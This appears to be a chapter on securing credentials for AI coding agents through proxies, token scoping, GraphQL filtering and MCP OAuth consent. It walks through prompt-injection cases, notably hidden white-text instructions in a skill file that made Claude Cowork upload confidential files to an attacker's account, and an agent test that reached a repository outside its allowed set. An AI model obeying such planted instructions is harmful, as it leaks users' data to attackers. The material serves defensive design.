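A placeholder is useless outside the proxy, but anyone who can send requests through the proxy can use it. fnox gives its proxy a random password for each session so that other users of a shared machine can't use the credentials. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents, has the same problem between agents, because each sandbox can see the sockets that lead to the others' proxies. It therefore requires every connection to include a random token that belongs to one sandbox.

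### Matching by host or by method and path

Docker matches a request by its host. Its GitHub service covers six hosts, including github.com, api.github.com and gist.github.com. Matching by host is easy to set up and rarely breaks when a provider adds a feature. But it also makes the token available for everything the provider offers on those hosts, including operations the agent will never need.

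fnox can also match the method, which is the verb at the start of a web request, and the path. One of its sample rules allows GET, POST and PATCH requests to api.github.com under /repos/example/. A request to delete something there would fail, and so would a request about another organization's repository. The user has to learn how the provider arranges its addresses, and some providers put the important distinction elsewhere. GitHub's GraphQL interface, for example, receives every query and every change as a POST to the same path, so a path rule can only allow or block all of them.

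Path rules have the same weakness as a file broker's text comparison, because the server may resolve a `..` in the path and act on a different repository. *Aegis OS* compares a canonical path for this reason, and the proxy should forward the path in the same form it checked.

| System | How the key gets into the request | Where the proxy puts it | What the request must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker, built-in services | Overwrites a header | A header fixed for each service | Host |
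| Docker, custom secrets on the user's computer | Replaces a placeholder | Named headers, or a default list | Host |
| Docker, custom secrets in its cloud | Overwrites a header | Authorization by default | Host |
| fnox | Replaces a placeholder | One header or one query parameter | Host, method and path |
| Gondolin | Replaces a placeholder | Any header, and optionally the query string | Host |

A wildcard widens any of these rules. In fnox, `*.s3.example.com` covers every name one level below s3.example.com, and any host that matches can receive the real value. The manual advises using wildcards only for domains the user controls or fully trusts.

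### OAuth tokens that arrive in a reply

OAuth is a standard that lets a user sign in to a service, which then issues a token to a program. The token first appears in the service's reply, so the user has no key to store beforehand. A proxy that changes only requests would pass the token to the agent.

By default, Docker's proxy masks the provider's reply by keeping the real token outside the sandbox and giving the program a placeholder. It must do the same when the program later exchanges a refresh token, a longer-lived secret, for a new access token. Masking works only if the proxy can find both tokens in the reply. For example, Docker requires the provider to return the refresh token in a field called `refresh_token`.

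A kit, Docker's term for an add-on that configures a sandbox, can turn masking off with a passthrough setting. This helps when the proxy can't interpret a provider's replies or when a program needs to read information inside the token. But the agent then holds a real token and can send it to any host the network policy allows. Masking is the better default, and where it fails, a stored API key is usually safer than passthrough.

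### Logins that never send the password

Injection depends on the client sending its credential, or something in its place, in a form the proxy can rewrite. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a login method called SCRAM in which the client proves it has the password without sending it. The server sends a random salt, and the client combines it with the password to get a value S. The client then computes

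K = HMAC(S, "Client Key")

proof = K ⊕ HMAC(H(K), M)

where H is a hash function, HMAC is a hash that uses a secret key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and M contains the messages of this login, including random numbers from both sides. A client that starts with a placeholder produces a proof for the wrong password. The placeholder appears nowhere in that proof, so the proxy has nothing to replace.

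A proxy with the real password could calculate a correct proof and substitute it for the client's. But the server's reply includes a signature that also depends on the password. The client would check that signature against the placeholder and reject it, so the proxy would have to forge the signature as well, and would then be carrying out both sides of the login.

sproxy, an open-source proxy for coding agents, does this openly by splitting the login in two. The agent's database client connects to a local address and logs in to sproxy with a token that lasts for one session. sproxy then logs in to the real database with the real password. The policy file fixes the database's address, so the client can't direct the password to another server. The drawback is that the proxy must handle PostgreSQL's own protocol, and each further database would need code of its own.

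SSH, which many developers use to reach Git repositories, has a similar solution. The client proves its identity by signing data with a private key. Docker connects the sandbox to a signing program on the user's computer, so processes in the sandbox can request signatures but can't copy the key. Client certificates also rely on a private key, but a proxy that decrypts the connection can't pass the client's proof on to the server, so it must either have its own certificate or let the connection through without reading it.

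### How an injected secret can still escape

The proxy puts the real key into each request it forwards, so the service could send the key back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. When Docker's proxy inserts a custom secret, it searches the reply for the original value and for its JSON-escaped, percent-encoded and base64 forms, and masks any it finds. If the reply is partial or uses an encoding the proxy can't read, the proxy returns an error instead. Docker warns that a service could still reveal a secret by splitting it across several fields, and that the proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages. Docker describes this filter only for custom secrets, so it may not cover the built-in services.

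Such filters are hard to get right. Ghosh tested one by fuzzing, or feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs. Replies with a status code below 100 skipped the filter. Sometimes the text that replaced a secret combined with the text around it to form the secret again. Parts of a secret could also survive when its value contained another secret's value. Ghosh fixed all three faults, but no filter can recognize every reversible change a service might make to a value. Injecting secrets only into an authentication header prevents more leaks, because far fewer services repeat that header than a name or a comment.

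A redirect is a reply that tells the client to request a different address. If the proxy returns the redirect to the client, the client's new request still contains only the placeholder, and the proxy checks the new host against its rules. A proxy that follows redirects itself could send the real key to a host no rule allows. Keys in query strings are riskier because servers may copy the query into the redirect's address. For this reason, fnox recommends putting keys in headers and masks query secrets that appear in responses.

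A server can also direct a credential to another address without a redirect. A private container registry, which stores software images, may tell clients to log in at a separate address. By default, Docker's proxy accepts only addresses on the registry's own host and those of a few known partners. The user can approve another address, but the host and path must match exactly, so approval for /jwt/auth doesn't cover /jwt/auth/.

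Ghosh found a related fault in how the proxy handled requests that named two destinations. The connection went to an approved host, but the first line of the request gave the address of another site. The proxy's check missed that address, so it forwarded the request with the real secret. A server that routes requests by their first line could have passed the secret to the other site. The proxy now refuses such requests.

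A misleading DNS answer gives the proxy the wrong network address for a host name. Certificate verification protects the key, because an attacker's machine can't present a valid certificate for api.github.com and the proxy drops the connection before sending the header. The answer could also point to a private address, such as the one where cloud providers issue credentials to their customers' machines, and the agent might obtain a new secret there. fnox and Ghosh both block private addresses by default. They also connect only to the address they checked, so a later DNS answer can't change the destination. microsandbox's *Secrets* describes checking allowed hosts against both the DNS answers and the server's TLS identity.

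When a proxy sends a key over unencrypted HTTP, it has no certificate to verify, and anyone on the network path can read the key. E2B's cloud sandbox limits injection to HTTPS, according to its documentation, *Injecting secrets into requests*. Docker forwards plain HTTP without adding a credential but rejects unencrypted OAuth token exchanges. fnox refuses plain HTTP to any host that has a rule. Refusing a request gives the developer a clear error, while forwarding it without a credential keeps public HTTP pages available.

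Log uploads can leak keys without an attacker, which makes the risk easy to overlook. Many agents send a monitoring service a record of their tool calls, including request headers, and these records contain placeholders. If a proxy replaced placeholders in request bodies and had a rule covering the monitoring service's host, it could put real keys in the uploaded log. Restricting replacement to an authentication header prevents this, but the proxy still needs a policy for placeholders it finds elsewhere. Ghosh's proxy blocks them in all traffic it can read, which catches attempted theft but also stops legitimate log uploads. microsandbox recommends letting the placeholder through to a known monitoring service, blocking it for unknown hosts, and shutting down the sandbox if an install script tries to send it out during a software release, because that build's output is no longer trustworthy.

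The proxy's logs can also expose secrets. In Gondolin, an operator's custom code may run after the proxy has inserted the key, so code that logs headers could record the real value. fnox logs the method, host, path and the secret's name, but never headers or bodies.

None of this helps if the agent can reach the key some other way. Docker can give an agent a private copy of a repository, but it still mounts the original read-only, so the agent can read a key in an untracked .env file. Ghosh's system refuses to start if any file in the workspace contains a stored secret's value. Docker can also fetch a key by running a command on the user's computer. It warns users to keep that command's code out of folders the agent can write to, because the agent could edit the code, which would then run with the user's rights.

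### A key the agent can use but not read

Together, these defences stop the agent from leaking the key, but the agent can still use it. The documentation of dvergr, an agent system that swaps placeholders in the same way, calls this the "use-not-read" residual. Suppose a customer's email persuades Maya's agent to paste customer addresses into an issue in the shop's public docs repository. The request goes to api.github.com with the placeholder in the correct header, so the proxy swaps in Maya's token. GitHub publishes the addresses, even though the token is still secure in her keychain.

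## Limiting what an agent can do with a credential it never sees

A credential-injecting proxy is a deputy like Hardy's compiler, because it holds an access token while the agent's request names which repository to act on. The operator therefore has to limit which requests the proxy adds the token to and what the token can do.

Suppose Maya's token can write to all forty of the shop's repositories. Two of them, docs and website, are public, and the rest are private. Her agent has to fix a bug in checkout, which is private. In Gallo's notation, C₀ contains only operations on checkout, while the proxy has privileges on all forty repositories.

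### Counting the repositories within reach

Under a host rule, the proxy adds the token to every request to GitHub, so the agent can change code in all forty repositories. It can also open issues in strangers' public repositories, because GitHub lets any account do that. Haulos adds in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* that a personal access token can create repositories, so an agent could copy private code into a new public one.

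A method-and-path rule could allow GET, POST and PATCH requests under /repos/shop/checkout/ and nothing else on api.github.com. The agent could then reach only that repository, and it couldn't create another because that request goes to a different path. A rule can also cover only part of a repository. NVIDIA's documentation for its OpenShell runtime includes one that allows PUT requests only for files in a docs folder.

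Blocking PUT requests alone does not protect code on GitHub. PUT is GitHub's usual request for changing a file, but a client can also create a commit with POST requests and move a branch to it with a PATCH. Git's own traffic goes to github.com and needs a separate rule. A sample in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* uses the path `/**/git-upload-pack`, which would let the agent download every repository the token can read.

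The operator can instead have GitHub enforce the limit. An organization can install a GitHub App, which has its own permissions and can create access tokens. According to AprovanLabs' *Create an installation access token for an app*, each token lasts one hour and covers every repository in the installation unless the request names specific ones. If the supervisor requests a token for the checkout repository alone, GitHub rejects changes to the other thirty-nine even when the proxy has a bug. The agent can still open issues in public repositories, since that needs no special permission.

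| Token | Proxy rule | Repositories whose code the agent can change | Private repositories it can read | Where it can open issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forty | Host | 40 | 38 | All forty, and strangers' public repositories |
| All forty | Path for checkout | 1 | 1 | checkout |
| All forty | Path for checkout, plus GitHub's GraphQL address | 40 | 38 | All forty, and strangers' public repositories |
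| checkout only | Host | 1 | 1 | checkout, docs, website, and strangers' public repositories |
| checkout only | Path for checkout | 1 | 1 | checkout |

The best choice is to combine a minted token with a path rule. The token keeps the agent out of the other private repositories even if the proxy's rule has a mistake, and the rule stops the agent from publishing data through GitHub issues, which the token alone would not prevent.

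As with the refund capabilities, the supervisor, not the agent, has to choose the repository. fnox can create a one-hour token for a project fixed in its configuration file, and neither that token nor the token used to create it reaches the agent. Ellipsis' *Permissions* describes a simpler version for the company's cloud agents, where each sandbox holds its own one-hour token. This design doesn't require intercepting encrypted traffic, but anyone who steals the token can use it from anywhere until it expires.

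A token is not limited to a single task just because the app using it acts for a user. According to Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the company's app works with whichever is narrower, the user's permissions or the app's. The agent's access is therefore M ∩ G in the earlier notation, which leaves out R, the grant for this run. If Maya and the app can both write to the same forty repositories, so can the agent.

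Haulos warns that an agent able to push code to even one repository may change its automated workflows, which then run with the repository's secrets and unrestricted network access. NVIDIA's sample policy blocks requests that approve a colleague's change or weaken a branch's protection. But rules based on a request's address cannot control the text of an issue.

### A session credential that the proxy exchanges

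A placeholder that stands for a secret gives the agent all the secret's permissions. A proxy can instead give each agent run its own credential with limits attached, even if every run ultimately uses the same real token.

Anthropic built its cloud version of Claude Code this way. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from the launch in October 2025, describes what happens when the agent pushes code:

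1. The git program in the sandbox sends the push to Anthropic's proxy with a credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential.
3. The proxy examines the push itself, for example to confirm that it updates only the configured branch.
4. The proxy attaches the real token and forwards the push to GitHub.

A thief who copied the session credential could use it only through the proxy and within that session's limits. The third step needs more than a path rule, because git puts branch names in the body of the request.

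Anthropic later loosened the proxy's limit on which branches a session can push to. An earlier version of *Configure cloud environments* said that a session could push only to its current working branch. According to the current version, the proxy rejects branch deletions and tag pushes but lets a session update any branch. Users who want a tighter limit have to set branch protection rules on GitHub.

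This moves the decision to a service with less information. GitHub applies its rules to the account Maya connected, and Anthropic notes that a rule doesn't stop a session if that account can bypass it. Suppose changes to the main branch need a review, but Maya can skip it because she is an administrator. An injected instruction could then make the agent push to main, and GitHub would accept the push as hers. The proxy could have refused the push, since it has a record of which session sent it. An operator who relies on GitHub's rules should connect an account that cannot bypass them.

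The proxy still enforces the repository limit. It serves API requests only for repositories the user has attached to the session and returns a 403 error for any others. The limit also covers downloads of source archives, even from public repositories. Ordinary files from public repositories arrive by another route, under the session's general network rules.

With one repository attached, the session credential is close to a capability for that repository. The client presents it explicitly, its permissions are limited, and Anthropic could cancel it without changing Maya's token. But it doesn't designate anything within its scope. If the agent has to read docs and change checkout, a single credential covering both also lets it change docs, while separate capabilities for reading docs and writing checkout would not.

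The exchange is also rights amplification, so the proxy has to apply the session's limits every time. For API calls, GitHub's command-line tool sends the same placeholder, `proxy-injected`, in every session. The proxy must therefore identify the session in some other way, and the permission applies automatically to whatever the tool requests, which is ambient authority with a much smaller scope.

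For other services, Anthropic offers "network secrets", which its proxy applies based only on the request's host. A secret applies in every session that uses the environment, regardless of who started it. Adding one usually also lets those sessions reach its host, even if their network settings would otherwise block it. Because the proxy doesn't limit what a key can do, the operator needs to get a key with narrow permissions from the service provider.

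### The Cowork file upload

A host rule can also fail when the agent brings a credential of its own. Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. In January 2026, two days after its release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this attack:

1. A user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files.
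2. The user also uploads a document that looks like a "skill", a file of reusable instructions. It contains hidden instructions in white, one-point text.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyze the folder with the skill.
4. The hidden text makes the agent send the largest file to Anthropic's file-upload service, using the attacker's API key.
5. The network control finds api.anthropic.com on its allowlist and lets the request through.
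6. The file appears in the attacker's Anthropic account.

Cowork did not ask the user to approve any step. PromptArmor used the small model Haiku for this demonstration. In a different demonstration, it got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records.

Johann Rehberger had found the same route in Anthropic's chat product. In *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, he writes that he reported it on October 25, 2025, and that Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope. Rehberger had suggested the eventual fix, letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

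The allowlist authorized a host but did not restrict the account. Anthropic serves all its customers from api.anthropic.com, and the key determines whose account receives a file, so the attacker's key designated the attacker's account as the recipient.

Whether the network control was strictly a confused deputy depends on what the agent was entitled to do. The attacker's key gave permission to store a file in the attacker's account, so the control contributed a route to Anthropic but no credential. If the agent was entitled to make any call to api.anthropic.com, the control carried out a grant that was too broad. If the agent was entitled only to calls on its user's account, the upload fell outside C₀ and the control used its own network access to perform it, which meets Gallo's condition and makes the control a confused deputy. The narrower entitlement fits the product's purpose better,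 since Cowork has no need to call the API for anyone but its user.

However, the usual remedy of making the requester present a credential would not have helped, because the requester here presented a valid one. The case is closer to Boebert's attack, with the uploaded document in place of the low file. A builder therefore has to control which credentials can leave the sandbox as well as which ones the proxy adds.

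*How we contain Claude across products* describes a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests with the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the machine because its servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. But Anthropic also says that only controls outside the machine's kernel are certain to survive if the agent gains full control inside the machine, so the proxy might not.

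Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", covering every function available at that host. The default allowlist for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `storage.googleapis.com`, where anyone can rent storage, so injected text could also supply a key for an attacker's storage there unless another control stops the request. Even with network access off, the session still communicates with the Anthropic API, and Anthropic warns that data may leave that way.

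### Discarding credentials that the sandbox supplies

OpenShell handles requests to language models differently. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes a local address, inference.local, which leads to a router outside the agent's control. For each request, the router:

1. checks that the method and path match an operation it supports, such as generating text or listing models;
2. removes the Authorization header that the sandbox sent;
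3. removes every other header that isn't on a short list for the provider;
4. replaces the model name with the one the operator chose;
5. adds the operator's credential and forwards the request.

An attacker's key would have no effect here, because the router discards it. The Cowork upload would also fail at the first step, since the supported operations don't include storing files.

The protection covers only this address. If the operator's network policy also allows api.anthropic.com, code in the sandbox can call it directly with any key, subject only to that policy. An operator who uses the router should therefore block the providers' own addresses.

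Stripping credentials also gives the sandbox ambient authority over the operator's account. Every sandbox on the same OpenShell gateway uses the same provider and model, so the provider can't tell one agent's requests from another's. Some choices can also remain in the headers. For example, the header list for OpenAI includes `openai-organization`, which selects an organization when a key belongs to several. If that choice matters, the operator should use a key that belongs to only one organization.

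A proxy can reject a request with an unfamiliar credential, as Anthropic's does, rather than replace the credential. Airut, Haulos's system for running coding agents, drops any credential that doesn't match the expected one. Replacement is more convenient because some client libraries require a key, even a dummy one, but rejection makes an attempted theft visible. A builder can get both benefits by accepting one known dummy value and rejecting everything else.

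### When one address serves every operation

In a REST interface, the method and path usually identify the operation and its object. GraphQL puts both in the body of the request. A client could send this to GitHub, with the identifiers simplified here:

```graphql
mutation UpdateCheckout {
  addComment(input: {subjectId: "checkout_issue_12", body: "Fixed"}) {
    clientMutationId
  }
  createIssue(input: {repositoryId: "docs", title: "Data", body: "..."}) {
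    clientMutationId
  }
}
```

Haulos discovered a gap in Airut's path rules when Claude ran a nightly security test against it. Airut's proxy limited REST requests to two groups of repositories but allowed every POST to /graphql. Claude used that endpoint to create an issue in a public repository outside both groups. Claude first attributed this to an overly broad token, but Haulos had issued the token for only two repositories. The request worked because the target repository was public.

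To judge such a request, a proxy has to read several parts of it:

- **The operation type.** A query reads data, a mutation changes it, and a subscription receives updates.
- **Every top-level field.** The example has two, addComment and createIssue. MuleSoft's gateway gives its rules the name of only the first one, so a rule that relied on that name to allow comments would also let the new issue through.
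- **The arguments.** Only `repositoryId` shows that the issue is for docs. In practice this is an opaque identifier, so the proxy needs a list that connects identifiers to repositories.

A client can give a GraphQL operation any name, so a rule that matches on a name like UpdateCheckout doesn't reliably limit what the request does. OpenShell's rules can match on operation names, and one of NVIDIA's samples blocks mutations whose names begin with "Admin". An agent could avoid that rule by renaming its request. Rules on fields are much stronger, and OpenShell requires every top-level field to match before it allows a request. But its GraphQL rules don't cover arguments, so a rule that allows createIssue allows it for any repository the token can reach.

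Queries are hard to limit as well. GitHub's `viewer` field returns the current user, and a client can follow it to the user's repositories and their files. A rule that allows `viewer` could therefore expose all thirty-eight private repositories, and the request contains no repository identifier to check. A token issued for checkout would prevent this.

A proxy can't see the operation in a persisted GraphQL query, which contains only a hash or identifier for text that the server already has. By default, OpenShell rejects these queries unless the operator registers what each one does. MuleSoft says that under one of its validation policies, a gateway that can't find the text skips the checks, logs a warning and forwards the request. A proxy that limits an injected credential should reject anything it can't interpret, including a body too large to inspect. OpenShell reads at most 65,536 bytes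 of a GraphQL request by default.

After the test, Haulos made Airut check the repository identifiers in each request and added an allowlist of GraphQL operations. Haulos thought it impractical to block GraphQL entirely because GitHub's command-line tool depends on it for routine work. Anthropic blocks GraphQL in its cloud sessions, whatever credential the client supplies, so commands such as `gh pr` and `gh issue` fail there and the agent has to use built-in tools or REST requests. Some GitHub features, such as the current version of Projects, have no REST equivalent, so the agent cannot use them.

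Blocking GraphQL is the better starting point for the shop, since REST covers everything the agent needs to fix a bug in checkout. Parsing GraphQL makes sense when a task requires it, but Haulos points out that extra code in the proxy creates more opportunities for exploitable bugs. GitHub's own system for running agents avoids much of this by moving operations such as creating a pull request from the agent's sandbox to the surrounding infrastructure.

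## Handling OAuth tokens and consent in a tool gateway

A credential-injecting proxy usually works with keys that an operator stored beforehand, but a tool gateway that serves many people often has each user sign in to an outside service and allow the gateway to use their account there. The gateway then has to record what each user agreed to and for which program. If it mixes these up, one program gets access that the user granted to another program.

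Many agent gateways are Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, and MCP uses OAuth for servers that a client reaches over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but a server that offers it over the web should follow the protocol's rules.

### The parties to an OAuth login

Suppose the shop runs an MCP gateway that support staff's agents use to open GitHub issues and refund payments. Maya is the user. The client is the program that requests access on her behalf, here the part of the agent's harness that connects to the gateway. The resource server is the service the client accesses, here the gateway. An authorization server signs Maya in, prompts her for consent and issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to each request. The token's audience is the service that should accept it.

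A login takes four steps:

1. The client opens Maya's browser at the authorization server and supplies its own identifier and a redirect address.
2. Maya signs in and approves.
3. The authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token.

Whoever controls the redirect address receives the authorization code. A safeguard called PKCE makes a stolen code useless to anyone except the client that began the login, because only that client has the secret needed to exchange the code for a token. PKCE doesn't help if the attacker's own client began the login.

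A client also needs an identifier before it can request authorization. With dynamic client registration, it sends the authorization server a name and a redirect address and gets an identifier back, with no person involved. This suits agents, whose clients may connect to servers that nobody knew about in advance. But Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 authorization servers offered it.

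Many gateways therefore act as an authorization server for the agents' clients, which can register themselves. Such a gateway is also a single client to GitHub, with a fixed identifier that the operator registered by hand.

### An old approval and a new client

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy attack on this arrangement. It requires four conditions: the gateway uses a fixed identifier with the outside service, clients can register themselves, the outside service remembers a user's consent, and the gateway doesn't ask for consent to each client. In the shop's case, the attack would go like this:

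1. Maya connects her agent. GitHub asks whether the shop's gateway may use her account, and she approves.
2. An attacker registers a client with the gateway and gives a redirect address on the attacker's own site.
3. The attacker sends Maya a link that starts a login for this client.
4. She clicks it, and the gateway sends her browser to GitHub under the gateway's fixed identifier.
5. GitHub recognizes the identifier, skips the consent page and returns a code to the gateway.
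6. The gateway exchanges that code for a GitHub token, creates a code of its own and sends Maya's browser to the attacker's site with it.
7. The attacker exchanges the gateway's code for a gateway token and uses the gateway's tools as Maya.

The gateway is the deputy. It relies on the approval Maya gave for her own agent, but grants access to the attacker, who supplied the redirect address. GitHub can't distinguish the two logins because both come from the same client. Maya's approval has become ambient authority for anyone who can register with the gateway. The attack doesn't depend on a language model making a mistake, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prevent it.

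The attacker never obtains the GitHub token and can do only what the gateway's tools allow, but those tools can allow a great deal. In a demonstration, Obsidian Security used a general API-calling tool in the payments company Square's MCP server to reach merchant profiles, transaction histories and bank account details.

### Recording consent for each client

The gateway must get the user's consent itself before it sends the browser to GitHub. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires this for every dynamically registered client of a gateway with a fixed identifier. The gateway keeps a list of the clients each user has approved and shows a consent page for any client that isn't on it.

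The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests at the outside service and the redirect address. The address is the most useful because an attacker can register a client under any name. To stop clickjacking, the gateway must prevent other sites from displaying the page in a frame. It must also reject forged submissions of the page's form. At each login, the redirect address must exactly match the registered one.

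Even a good consent page fails if the gateway doesn't check who filled it in. Square's server had a consent page, but an attacker could get past it:

1. The attacker starts a login and approves the malicious client in the attacker's own browser.
2. The server replies with a link to Square's login service. The attacker copies this link instead of following it.
3. The victim opens the copied link. Square's login service remembers the earlier approval and doesn't ask again.
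4. The server receives a valid reply, treats the malicious client as approved and sends it a code for the victim's account.

To prevent this, the gateway generates a random value, called the state, when the user approves. It stores the value in a cookie or session belonging to that browser and includes it in the link to the outside service. The gateway accepts the service's reply only if its state matches the one stored for that browser. In the attack on Square, the victim's browser would have had no matching value.

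If the gateway sets the cookie when it displays the page rather than when the user approves, the victim's browser can have a valid cookie without any approval.

Obsidian Security found that an attacker who controls a subdomain of the gateway's site can also get around the cookie by planting their own cookie in the victim's browser, so that the two values match. It demonstrated this against the MCP server of Wix, a website builder, by simulating a hijacked subdomain on a local machine. Giving the cookie a name that begins with `__Host-` prevents the attack, because a browser accepts such a cookie only from the exact host that will receive it.

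### Failures in deployed servers

FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, had the first two faults, one after the other. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes a FastMCP server that acted as an authorization server toward clients and as a single client toward Microsoft's Entra ID. An attacker could exploit an existing approval to take over an account. Snyk's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy') Affecting fastmcp package* (2025) credits Den Delimarsky with discovering the flaw. Version 2.13.0 fixed it.

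A later report showed that an attacker could still approve a client and pass the resulting GitHub link to a victim. FastMCP didn't check that the browser returning from GitHub was the one that had given consent, according to the Dutch cybersecurity centre's *CVE-2026-27124* (NCSC-NL, 2026). Version 3.2.0 added the check. The report confirmed the attack only with GitHub, but FastMCP's code handled every login provider the same way.

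Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register, but clients registered before the change kept theirs, so the attack still worked through those older clients. An operator who tightens registration also has to review or delete existing clients.

Other servers put the client's redirect address inside the state in a form that anyone could decode and change. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database service with this fault. An attacker could replace the address, re-encode the state and send the victim the altered link, and the server would then send the authorization code to the attacker. The gateway should send only a random state and keep the matching address in its own records.

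These faults were still appearing in late 2026. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* (2026) reports that the security company Salt found account takeover paths at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. One possible weakness was that a service applied a user's approval of an official AI integration to a malicious program. Salt's announcement gave no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

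The problem also predates MCP. Luo (2025), in *Back to the Future*, cites earlier one-click attacks on 24 major platforms, including voice assistants and workflow tools, that held tokens for their users.

Operators can limit the damage by accepting only certain redirect addresses at registration, such as those on the user's own computer or on approved domains. This is worth doing, but it doesn't replace the consent page. In the IETF mailing-list thread *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, Aaron Parecki quotes existing OAuth guidance that an attacker can use even a correctly registered redirect address for phishing.

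### Forwarding a token issued for another service

After a client logs in, the gateway has to call the service behind it. Suppose the agent's client already has a token for the shop's support system, which handles refunds. The client could send that token to the gateway, which could forward it to the support system. MCP's guidance calls this token passthrough and forbids it.

The design has some appeal. The gateway adds no authority of its own, so Maya's rights limit every refund, and the requester presents its own permission much as it would present a capability. But the token identifies a person and a service, not a payment, so it doesn't designate what the agent may act on. Passthrough also creates new problems:

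- The client can take the same token straight to the support system and avoid any limits the gateway imposes.
- If the gateway doesn't check whom a token is for, a thief can use the gateway with a token stolen elsewhere.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.
- The support system's log may not show that the request came through the gateway.

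The first problem matters most for a mediator, because an agent that can reach the support system directly can bypass the gateway. Obsidian Security examined one unnamed MCP server that combined token passthrough with missing consent. An attacker could obtain a token containing the victim's username and access key, which also worked directly on the service's API, without the MCP server.

Under the current rules, an MCP server must accept only tokens meant for itself and must use a separate token for the service behind it. When the client requests a token, it includes the MCP server's address in the `resource` parameter, defined in the IETF's *RFC 8707*. The authorization server can then record that address as the token's audience, so every other service can reject the token.

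Audience binding depends on the authorization server honoring the `resource` parameter. An MCP client must send the parameter even to a server that ignores it, in which case the gateway needs another way to verify that the token is meant for it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026), FastMCP versions before 2.14.2 ignored the client's `resource` value and issued tokens for a general base address, so a token for one MCP server could work at another. A client has no standard way to notice this. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server state the resource in its reply so that the client can compare it with its request.

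### One refund under three arrangements

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines token exchange, which a gateway can use to get its separate token. The gateway sends the authorization server the token it received from Maya's client, along with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token for the support system.

The new token can take one of two forms. Under impersonation, it identifies only Maya. Under delegation, it identifies Maya and also the party acting for her. A delegation token for a refund might contain these fields:

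```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "https://support.shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "act": { "sub": "tool-gateway" }
}
```

The token's `sub` field identifies the user, `aud` identifies the service the token is meant for, `scope` gives the kind of operation, and `act` identifies the party acting for the user. Delegation suits a gateway better than impersonation, because impersonation leaves the gateway out of the record.

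Suppose Maya's agent asks the gateway to refund $12 of payment 8841. The gateway could call the support system with a service account it uses for everyone, with Maya's forwarded token, or with a token from a delegated exchange.

| | Shared service account | Passthrough | Exchange with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gateway sends | Its own key | The token it received | A new token for the support system |
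| Whom the support system can identify | The gateway | Maya | Maya, and the gateway acting for her |
| Whose rights limit the refund | The gateway's | Maya's | Maya's, within the token's scope |
| Can the support system tell Maya's requests from Tom's? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it tell that the gateway was involved? | Yes | Not from the token | Yes |
| Can it tell that Maya chose payment 8841? | No | No | No |

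With the shared account, the gateway could put Maya's name in an ordinary field, but the support system would have to trust the gateway to fill it in correctly. The gateway would also have to enforce every difference between Maya's rights and Tom's. Shared accounts are still attractive because they are easy to set up. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* warns that developers are creating countless service account passwords and static keys for agents, and predicts that attackers will find them.

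A gateway can also create a shared account by accident. Huang and others, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization regardless of who is calling. If Maya logs in first and the gateway then uses her token for Tom's agent, GitHub attributes both users' requests to Maya. The gateway should store each token under the user it belongs to and look it up by the verified identity in the incoming token, never by a tool argument.

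Token exchange works well for the shop because its authorization server can issue tokens for both the gateway and the support system. An outside company may not accept the shop's tokens, so the gateway still needs a separate login there and all the consent checks that go with it. MCP's core rules require a separate token but don't require the gateway to get it through RFC 8693.

The record also becomes less useful when several programs act in turn. The `act` field can contain earlier actors, so the token could identify the gateway and, inside that entry, Maya's agent. But according to an IETF draft, earlier actors are informational only under RFC 8693, so the support system can log the agent's identity but can't base its decision on it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules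 for preserving and checking a chain of actors over several exchanges, and proposes some. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe agents that act for users. A builder can't yet assume that other companies' services support either draft.

### What changed between 2025 and July 2026

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, required no authentication. The March 2025 revision added an authorization framework based on OAuth. The June 2025 revision classified MCP servers as resource servers and required clients to name the resource they wanted a token for. In November 2025, the protocol began to favour client ID metadata documents for client registration.

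With this method, the client's identifier is a web address where the client publishes its name and redirect addresses. An attacker can publish such a document only at an address they control, so a consent page can show a domain name that the attacker can't simply make up. The method can't by itself stop a malicious program on the user's computer from impersonating a client whose redirect address is on that computer.

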